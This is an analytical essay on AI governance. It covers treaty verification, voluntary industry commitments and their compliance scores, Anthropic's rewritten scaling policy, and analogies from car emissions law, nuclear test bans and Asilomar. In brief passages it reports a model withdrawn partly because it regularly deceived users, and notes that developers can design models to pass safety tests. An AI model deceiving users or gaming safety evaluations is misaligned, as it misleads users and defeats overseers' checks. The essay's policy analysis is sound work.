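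The essayist also recommends choosing the option whose worst regret is smaller. The worst regret from pausing is permanent subordination to a rival, while the worst from cheating is a limited penalty, so this rule favours cheating. But the rule doesn't account for how likely each outcome is. The essayist also concedes in a footnote that it gives a different answer if cheating can end in extinction or nuclear war.

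All this applies to a race with a final winner. Askell and colleagues call the case for a definitive endpoint speculative, and think that developers may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. Most AI laws also forbid things that could never give anyone control of the world. For example, a company that lets its shopping agent spend money without asking gets some extra sales and perhaps a fine, and faces the same regulator the next year.

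### What inspectors can see

The chance of getting caught depends heavily on what the law forbids. A company can't sell a banned product to millions of people without customers and rivals noticing. If it skips an internal safety test, the regulator may never find out unless an employee reports it. Secretly training a frontier model falls between these two in how easily it can be detected. Katzke and Futerman think that a project to build superintelligence would need data centres so large that foreign governments could easily observe their construction, and that whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips could also help expose it. They admit that observation would become harder if developers could spread the training over many sites or do it with far less computing power.

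Katzke and Futerman also draw on arms control research to explain a problem with monitoring. Inspectors have to learn enough to confirm compliance, but the more they learn, the more secrets the inspected party gives away. This problem is easiest to manage when the forbidden activity looks different from permitted ones and the economy doesn't depend on it. They conclude that a treaty controlling AI in general would probably fail, but one covering only superintelligence could work.

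David Krueger goes further in *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it*. He claims that an international treaty to stop AI by dismantling the supply chain for AI chips would be easier to monitor and enforce than one that allows some AI development and forbids the rest. Under a partial treaty, inspectors would need to know where all the chips are and what each is computing. A list of permitted uses might not help, because somebody could break a forbidden task into permitted pieces. Governments would also have to agree on safety tests, but no existing test can show that an AI won't go rogue, and developers can design models to pass the tests.

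Krueger's best argument is about how much time other governments would have if one abandoned a treaty. Under a partial treaty, that government would already have the chips. It might train a more powerful model in months, or adapt an existing one in days, which would leave the others very little time to respond without force. If there were no chips or chip factories, it would have to rebuild the industry first, and the others would probably have years to negotiate.

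Krueger sets aside the political difficulty of getting such a treaty. A commenter objected that a government's refusal to comply is as political as its refusal to sign, so counting only the first is odd. Krueger replied that one can imagine choosing the policy by magic, but not choosing how people behave afterwards. That is a fair way to compare how enforceable two treaties are, but it doesn't show which of them governments might adopt. *Treaties, regulations and research can be complements* largely agrees with Krueger, but objects to treating treaties and regulation as rivals, because they use many of the same capacities and address different problems.

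In the payoff table, a complete stop raises q, because any large chip factory would be a breach. It also raises the temptation to cheat, since a lone violator would have the only advanced AI, and it requires everyone else to give up far more. Krueger's claim is most convincing for superintelligence, where a single undetected breach could be irreversible. For ordinary products, the reverse is probably true. A regulator can buy a shopping agent and test whether it asks before spending money, and a company gains little by removing that step.

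## Did joint promises without legal force hold?

A joint promise falls between a precaution that one company can drop and a law backed by fines. Each developer knows what its rivals have said they will do, but there is no legal penalty for breaking the promise. If developers connected their systems mainly because none of them trusted the others to hold back, a joint promise might have partly fixed that. Governments collected two large sets of such promises, in 2023 and 2024. Companies have kept many of the easy ones, but Anthropic, which had spelled out the most demanding one in the greatest detail, withdrew it in February 2026.

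### What the companies promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), share information about risks with each other and with governments, guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study the risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

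The White House presented the promises as a stopgap. It said in its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, that it was also developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. The companies agreed to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The next administration rescinded the executive order but left the promises in place.

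The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Read literally, it did not cover a new model that only equalled GPT-4. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

The second set of promises came on 21 May 2024, when the UK government and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed at the White House. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

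Unlike the White House commitments, these came with a deadline. Each company agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy linking dangerous capabilities to planned safeguards, before France hosted the next summit in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. Companies also promised, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds (full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

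On paper, that could harm a company as much as isolation would have. But each company set its own thresholds and could revise its approach as long as it explained the change publicly. A company whose model was approaching a threshold could therefore raise the threshold and still claim to have kept its word.

The deadline seems to have worked fairly well. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count twelve companies with such frameworks by March 2026. The twelve include Anthropic, which had published its own before the summit. If their count is complete, at least four of the original sixteen signatories still had no such framework a year after the deadline.

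### Scoring the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the earlier set. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and looked for evidence in the sixteen signatories' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

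The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best, with 25 out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The scores for individual promises are more informative than the averages. The table's middle column is a rough judgement of how burdensome each promise is to keep, and the numbers come from Wang and colleagues.

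| Promise | What it costs the company | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | Almost nothing, since this is also advertising | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | Very little | 16 |
| Say what the model shouldn't be used for | Very little | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | Some staff time and perhaps some secrets | 9 |
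| Share non-public information with the government | Outside scrutiny of its models | 2 |
| Red-team for every kind of risk on the list | Specialist staff, and delay if they find something | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Continuous monitoring of its own employees | 1 |

The pattern roughly fits the usefulness argument. Every company told the public how capable its models were, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving a government institute access to test theirs.

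But some companies with low scores may have kept their promises without saying so, since only one of the eight commitments obliged them to publish anything. This is quite likely for the security of model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven companies scored zero, because describing defences helps attackers. (The paper's results section gives an average of 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no company getting full marks, it can't exceed 21%.) Several signatories also barely develop models and have few weights to guard.

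Eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on the commitment to bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and the average score was 34%. Secrecy can't explain these scores. A bounty only works if people know about it, so a company that has one should want to advertise it. Bounties are also not very expensive, so cost is evidently only part of the explanation. Some companies seem to have neglected a cheap promise because nobody was checking.

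Wang and colleagues were generous in other places. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them make no models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The 53% average therefore doesn't mean that companies broke about half their promises.

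The scores also don't measure how much the promises changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Those six may have kept their promises better, or they may have promised things they were already doing. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September ones 45%, although both groups had more than fifteen months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's existing practices were already closer to what it promised. To separate these explanations, they recommend that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they did because of it.

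### A promise to pause

None of the 30 indicators tests whether a company would hold back a valuable product. The best evidence on that comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. Anthropic could change this policy without asking any other company. But it cited the policy as a way of meeting its White House and Seoul commitments, and many companies modelled their own frameworks on it. The policy's history is therefore the closest thing so far to a test of the Seoul promise not to deploy.

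The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such rules, Anthropic called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

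The policy required Anthropic to have a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL, in place for any model that reached a certain capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help somebody with an undergraduate science degree to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. ASL-3 meant robust protection against misuse and enough security to stop criminals from stealing the model's weights. If Anthropic couldn't manage this in time, even with stopgap measures, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause the training of any equally capable model until the security was ready. Anthropic expected to need ASL-4, which included security against hackers working for governments, for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research.

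The policy always had an escape clause. Williams and Freund recount that the original clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened it in the second version of the policy. By version 2.2, a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The stated rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, the company would admit the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

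Anthropic kept most of the smaller promises in the policy but adjusted some of them. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the effect on safety to be minimal, and the new version of the policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. It announced that same month that it had put ASL-3 into effect. Both changes may have been reasonable, but Anthropic was relaxing requirements that it had to meet itself.

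### What changed on 24 February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains the commitment to pause. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which each developer does worse by holding back alone. It argued that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told a journalist that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

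The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards in the first group and promised to maintain or improve all of them. They include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, controls on which users can get exemptions, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and several security measures.

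Anthropic moved the more demanding safeguards to the "industry-wide recommendations". One is security at roughly the level the research organisation RAND calls SL4, designed to stop government hackers from stealing model weights. Another is that before proceeding with an AI that could automate AI research, a developer should make a strong argument that the system won't cause a catastrophe on its own. Anthropic says it will work towards these recommendations and lobby for them but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

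Anthropic promised more openness in place of the pause. It will publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. It will also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade itself against them, though it describes these goals as public targets, not hard commitments. It must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers an exceptionally capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

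Three more pledges depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has an exceptionally capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make a strong case for safety, it will match them, and delay until it does. If one rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to copy it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

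Williams and Freund point out that the new policy changes Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless, whereas it now begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals are careful. The two policies might often lead to the same result if every company could see what the others were doing. But when Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are, which is probably most of the time, only the old policy required strong safeguards.

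### Why keep a promise that only you can enforce?

Holden Karnofsky, who proposed tool AI in 2011, helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, where he led the rewrite. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He sees no plausible way to keep out government hackers that soon without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or doing something almost as drastic. Anthropic (2026) makes a similar point in its announcement, citing RAND's finding that the highest security level, SL5, is "currently not possible".

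Karnofsky also thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, so he doesn't regard the present race as a prisoner's dilemma. He doesn't expect a pause to alarm governments into acting either. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time, and a company that paused during it might just seem to be raising a false alarm.

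His most interesting argument is that Anthropic's policy made it harder for the company to assess its models honestly. If it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a very damaging pause, so people at the company felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think they reached any unreasonable conclusions. But any promise that a company enforces against itself has this serious weakness, because the company runs the test and gains more from a favourable result when the promise is stricter.

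There was already some sign of strain in Anthropic's policy, because the company raised a threshold at about the time it was becoming hard to stay below. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior researcher, which was the threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Reaching the old threshold would have required a written case that the model's risks were acceptable, not an automatic pause, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. Karnofsky says he had already been pushing for the rewrite for about a year.

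Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this was a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance, but argues that people had relied on the old commitment, some when deciding whether to support the company. He quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company.

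The escape clause is only a partial defence. It let Anthropic relax its safeguards after a rival had crossed a threshold without proper safeguards, or was about to. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross first, unless it is clearly ahead. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but points out that it could always revise the policy. Even Habryka, who wants Anthropic to stop scaling, doesn't think it should do so just to honour the old text, which he considers unworkable.

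Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, started out fairly negative and became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pledge, because a report that admits to high risk while justifying the release won't cause the public reaction that a broken pledge would have. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without becoming more open in exchange. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to redact. They add that if collective action is really the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

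They defend the decision partly because they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. They think openly dropping the pledge was better than keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it and using the escape clause, which would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They also value the risk reports, particularly those on models not yet available to the public, and stress that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards.

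This seems broadly right, but it makes the old promise look like weaker evidence for self-regulation. If informed observers never expected Anthropic to pause, the pledge restrained the company much less than its wording implied.

### After the rewrite

Anthropic published four more versions by July 2026, and none of them restored the commitment to pause. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

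Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, tightened one disclosure rule and loosened another. Anthropic must now disclose in general terms when it has removed something from a public risk report, but it has to show the complete report to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic also says that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where none of its three competitor pledges applies. This is a statement of intent, and an outsider would struggle to show that Anthropic had not strongly considered a pause.

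No law required OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that the company did so in September 2026, partly because the model regularly deceived users. That decision meant giving up one model, whereas Karnofsky feared that the old pledge would make Anthropic stop development, possibly for years, while its rivals carried on.

### How far promises can go without penalties

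Voluntary promises have had some practical effect. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models are much harder to trick into helping with weapons than they would have been without its voluntary policy, because a public target, and the embarrassment of missing it, got many busy teams with other priorities to cooperate. Anthropic had expected ASL-3 security to occupy 5–10% of its employees, and its filters sometimes block legitimate customers. Yet it has maintained these safeguards since May 2025 and describes the burden as reasonable.

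The promises also spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies built similar filters against biological weapons. Legislators in California and New York later required such frameworks. Karnofsky thinks it is much easier for governments to require what companies already do.

The promises haven't given each company a reason to believe that its rivals will make large sacrifices at the same time. Anthropic has pledged to match careful competitors, but only if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are careful. Suppose it has four such competitors, and each has an 80% chance of both taking strong precautions and being able to prove it. If these chances are independent, the chance that all four do so is only 41%. One careless or secretive rival releases Anthropic from the pledge, and neither the White House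 nor the Seoul commitments gave anyone the power to inspect that rival or make it change.

The episode counts against relying on voluntary restraint when it would stop a company from competing. It is much weaker evidence that a law would fail in the same way, because Anthropic could drop its pledge by itself and probably would have done so whether or not laws can hold. The reason it gave fits the view that laws can hold slightly better. The document that dropped the pledge said that the best way to carry out Anthropic's recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide whether their arguments for safety are good enough. Anthropic may have meant this, or may have written it because it sounds better than admitting to commercial pressure. The way to find out is to see how it behaves when a legislature proposes such oversight.

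## What happened when earlier voluntary norms became law?

Governments have sometimes given legal force to a restraint that people had adopted voluntarily. Three such cases bear on AI more directly than most history does, because largely the same people faced largely the same restraint before and after it became binding. European carmakers went from a promise about carbon dioxide emissions to a regulation with fines, the nuclear powers from an informal halt in testing to a treaty, and American biologists from their own rules on gene splicing to a condition of their research grants. The comparisons are imperfect because lawmakers and negotiators changed each restraint as they made it binding.

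### Carmakers and carbon dioxide

In 1998, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre (g/km) by 2008. This was about 25% below the 1995 level of 186 g/km, according to the reference site DieselNet. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same promise for 2009. The industry hoped to avoid EU legislation, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005).

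All three groups missed the target. ACEA's cars averaged 153.4 g/km in 2008, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010), so its members made about 70% of the cut they had promised. The Japanese and Korean makers came closer, at 143.6 and 142.8 g/km in 2009, but the recession and government payments for scrapping old cars helped them that year by moving buyers towards smaller models.

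The promise was weak partly because the members of each association had to reach the target together. A company that built cleaner cars shared the credit with rivals that didn't, and nobody could say that any single company had broken its word. Customers also kept buying more powerful cars, and average engine power rose from 77 kilowatts in 2002 to 84 in 2007. In *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), the campaign group Transport & Environment says the failure was already clear by 2006 and prompted the binding targets.

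The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) kept the same measure, average grams per kilometre, but gave each manufacturer its own target and charged those that missed it. The average for all new cars had to fall to 130 g/km, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and then to 95 g/km from 2020. A manufacturer over its target paid €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each one after that, and from 2019 it paid €95 per car for every excess gram.

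The penalties were large. Daimler's cars averaged 166.8 g/km in 2009, and their target under the new formula would have been 135 g/km. If Daimler had sold the same 666,000 cars in 2015, it would have owed about €1.85 billion before any credits, or nearly €2,800 per car.

However, the law was slower than the plan it replaced. The Commission had wanted an average of 120 g/km by 2012. The regulation set a target of 130 g/km, left the other 10 grams to measures such as biofuels, and didn't apply the target to every new car until 2015.

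The table shows how fast the official laboratory figure fell before and after the law. The annual rates come from the Commission's figures and, for later years, from those of EU auditors and the European Environment Agency. The countries and the test changed somewhat over time, so small differences don't mean much.

| Period | Legal position | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Voluntary promise | 1.1% |
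| 2006–2009 | The Commission announces a law, and the EU passes it | 3.3% |
| 2009–2019 | Binding law, with fines from 2012 | 1.7% |
| 2019–2023 | Binding law, with a much stricter target from 2020 | 7.9% |

Carmakers had faced a vague threat of legislation since 1998, but it became much more believable in February 2007, when the Commission announced that it would propose a law. Emissions then fell three times as fast as before, even though no company could yet be fined. Transport & Environment attributes the new fuel-saving models of 2008 partly to the coming regulation, but also to record oil prices and new car taxes. The recession contributed too.

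The slower progress from 2009 to 2019 was even worse than it looks. The European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024) compares the laboratory figures with emissions on the road. Over those ten years the laboratory figure fell by 16%, but the road figure fell by less than 7%. Road emissions had been 17% above the laboratory result in 2009 and were about 38% above it by 2018, mainly because manufacturers exploited loopholes in a test designed in the 1970s. (The figures from the voluntary years come from the laboratory too, so they probably flatter the industry as well.)

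Most of this was legal. Between 2013 and 2019 manufacturers paid only about €20 million in fines, and most of the companies that paid made luxury sports cars. The other manufacturers met their targets but achieved little of what the targets were for. Weak checking helped them. When the auditors later visited three countries, they found that the authorities in two had not carried out the required checks on manufacturers.

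The law began to work on the road in 2020, when the target dropped to 95 g/km. Manufacturers could no longer get there by optimising for the test, so they sold electric cars, whose share of new registrations rose from 2.2% in 2019 to 6.2% in 2020 and 13.5% in 2022. Governments were also subsidising buyers, so the target doesn't deserve all the credit. And the EU softened the blow with various concessions, such as counting a low-emission car more than once in a company's average. Without them, the auditors calculate, manufacturers would have owed about €12.7 billion for 2020. They actually owed about €0.5 billion. (Without the concessions, they would presumably have sold a different mix of cars, so €12.7 billion is an upper limit.)

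Carmakers still found new gaps in the rules. Plug-in hybrids counted as low-emission cars because the test assumed people would mostly drive them on electricity. Data from about 122,000 of them showed they emitted 3.5 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Emissions from cars with only a combustion engine hardly fell, because the cars became heavier and more powerful as their engines became more efficient.

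The law did allow regulators to correct its flaws. The EU made a more realistic test compulsory for new models from 2017, after the "dieselgate" scandal over cheating in pollution tests, and this closed about half of the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions. Since 2021 every new car has also had to carry a meter that records its real fuel consumption, which gives regulators the data to track the gap. The correction is still incomplete. Russel (2024), in *CO2 emissions from cars in the EU 14% higher than manufacturers claim*, reports research showing that the gap under the new test grew from 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022.

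Lawmakers have also begun to relax the rules. New cars averaged 96.7 g/km of CO2 in 2025, about 3 grams above the latest target, according to provisional data from the European Environment Agency. Carmakers can avoid fines for that year if they do better later, because the EU now averages their results over 2025 to 2027. The existing law requires new cars to emit no CO2 from 2035. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a 90% cut instead, and in November 2026 the European Parliament's environment committee voted 48 to 30 for 87.5%, with extra credits for using low-carbon steel, as The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026) reports.

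A supporter of the usefulness argument could fairly cite this retreat and the decade in which companies obeyed the law only on paper. But even the committee's weaker target is roughly 14 g/km before credits, a tenth of the level that carmakers promised in 1998 and failed to reach. The law has been in force in some form for seventeen years and has changed what companies sell, though it took eleven years to do much about emissions on the road.

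### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a formal ban. Neither was legally required to continue the halt, but it lasted nearly three years despite the arms race, probably partly because large explosions are hard to hide. France had made no such promise and carried out its first test in February 1960.

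The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. In October the Soviets exploded a 50-megaton bomb. The National Security Archive (2003) describes pressure on both sides to resume, including from Americans who wanted to develop small battlefield weapons. The moratorium ended much as the simple repeated game predicts, with one breach, immediate retaliation and no restraint afterwards.

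Talks on a complete ban had meanwhile stalled over inspections. The United States insisted on them. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy and might discover that it had far fewer usable weapons than it claimed, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. In September 1961 President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a narrower ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The treaty the three governments signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, but not underground.

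That treaty has lasted. None of its three original parties has openly resumed testing in the atmosphere, and more than a hundred other countries have joined. France and China stayed out and kept testing there for years.

The treaty held after an informal promise on the same subject had collapsed, but its legal form may not be the reason. It created no inspectorate and no fines, and the Atomic Heritage Foundation recounts that talks in Moscow that July had failed to produce a system of verification. Legal force here meant a formal public commitment that a government would find embarrassing to repudiate. That has some value, but it is much weaker than a regulator's power to impose a €1.85 billion penalty.

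The change in scope probably mattered more. The moratorium had stopped all testing, so a government that kept to it gave up developing and checking new weapons. The treaty let both sides continue testing underground, and they did. This fits the Mechanize founders' proposed criterion of whether a technology has a substitute. Nuclear weapons had none, but underground tests could replace tests in the air. The governments' motives had also changed, because the public had become alarmed about radioactive fallout and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both leaders.

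The treaty therefore supports the modest claim that rivals can keep to a ban for decades if they can detect breaches without inspectors and still get most of what they want another way. It stopped the fallout, to everybody's benefit, but not the arms race. An AI treaty with the same structure might end one dangerous practice while developers kept building more capable systems by other means.

### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

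In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join it together as recombinant DNA. Some feared they would accidentally create a dangerous germ. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would splice in DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours.

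Scientists seem to have respected the moratorium until they met at Asilomar, in California, seven months later. Fredrickson's description of the field in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) suggests why. He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, from 1975. The field was a small community whose members judged one another's grant applications, and scientists received credit for a discovery only after publishing it. Anyone who did a forbidden experiment would have had to disclose it to benefit from it. An AI company, by contrast, can sell access to a model without revealing how the model was trained.

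About 150 people attended the conference in February 1975. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence, strict liability and the possibility that the secretary of labor would write their rules. This made them more determined to reach their own agreement, just as the threat of legislation had encouraged the carmakers' promise. The next morning they voted that work should resume with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had sat on the committee that proposed the moratorium.

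The scientists' statement gained legal force the day after the conference, when an NIH committee adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. A laboratory that ignored the rules now risked its grants as well as its reputation. Losing grants was a powerful sanction for universities, but it did not apply to companies that took no federal money. Congress debated bills that would have gone further but never passed one.

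The rules slowed the research, probably by two or three years at most. For example, they put experiments that used random fragments of mammalian DNA in the highest hazard class, so researchers had to do them in special facilities that few had. NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, and then loosened them quickly in the early 1980s.

Two explanations for that relaxation fit the dates. The first is that none of the hazards the scientists had debated had appeared, as Fredrickson notes, looking back after some fifteen years. The second is that the technique had become valuable. Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, received a patent on it in 1980 that eventually earned about $255 million for the two universities and the inventors, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025). The article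 also describes a man who knew at the time of the conference that money was at stake but kept quiet because telling the others would probably have wrecked the meeting.

The usefulness argument predicts that officials will relax a rule as the forbidden activity becomes more profitable. But a sensible regulator would also relax a rule when the danger turns out to be smaller than people feared. We can't tell from Asilomar which reason mattered more, because the profits and the reassuring evidence arrived together. It does show that relaxing a law isn't always bad for safety. If a government loosens an AI law, it makes sense to ask whether reassuring evidence about the danger came first. The Asilomar rules also didn't disappear. In 1990, the NIH committee was still meeting, and its guidelines still contained parts of the original agreement.

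### From company frameworks to AI statutes

Voluntary AI norms have also begun to become law. Williams and Freund describe developers' frontier safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A separate code of practice spells out the EU act's requirements for the most capable models. The connection was deliberate, at least in California. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 53, announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", with a link to the promises that companies had made in Seoul.

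At that stage, the bill let the largest developers remove trade secrets from the safety protocols and risk evaluations they had to publish, and gave them 15 days to report the most serious incidents. It also protected employees who revealed critical risks. Illinois has since passed its own law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

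One clear advantage of turning the frameworks into law is that the law applies to companies that never wrote one. When some of the Seoul signatories missed their own deadline, nobody could make them produce a framework.

But the most demanding Seoul promise, not to develop or deploy a model that is too risky, mostly did not become law. A company can meet every disclosure duty and still release any model it likes. SB 53 does require a developer to follow its published framework, but the developer writes that framework and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

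The first months of SB 53 showed that the law does little to protect a promise to stop. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on 24 February. That commitment was in a separate policy from the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic keeps to meet its legal obligations.

The EU rules come closer to requiring a stop. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, using criteria they choose themselves. The AI Act itself lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model or have it withdrawn from the market, and no voluntary framework contained anything like that power. But officials have to decide to use it, and the rules set no fixed level of danger at which a developer must stop without being told.

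The 2009 car regulation stopped manufacturers from choosing the most important number, their emissions target. If it had worked like SB 53, carmakers could have complied without building any cleaner cars, because the law would have required them only to publish their own targets, report serious problems, and explain any increase in a target.

The difference is partly political. Legislators find it easier to require what companies already do, as Karnofsky argues, and California's governor had vetoed Wiener's more demanding bill, SB 1047, the year before. The difference is also partly technical. European officials could measure emissions in grams per kilometre, which everybody accepted even though the test reflected real driving badly, but nobody has an equivalent measure of how dangerous an AI model is. The officials also had about ten years of data by the time they imposed fines, because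 the EU had set up a monitoring scheme in 2000, while the promise was still voluntary.

This is a reason to think better of the disclosure laws than their contents alone would justify. Published risk evaluations and incident reports could provide the data for stricter rules later, as the monitoring scheme did for cars. But emissions on the road didn't begin to fall steadily until 22 years after the carmakers' promise, and a similar delay would worry people who expect AI to become dangerous within a few years.

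### Which norms become law?

Governments tend to turn norms into law when they think they can enforce them, so these cases aren't a random sample. Someone who studies only the norms that became law will get too optimistic an idea of what law can do.

Suppose there are 100 voluntary norms, 50 easy to enforce and 50 hard. Governments turn 40 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones into law. The laws succeed 80% of the time for the easy norms and 20% for the hard ones. A historian who examines all 50 laws will count 34 successes and conclude that law works 68% of the time. But if the next proposal is a hard one, its chance of success is only 20%.

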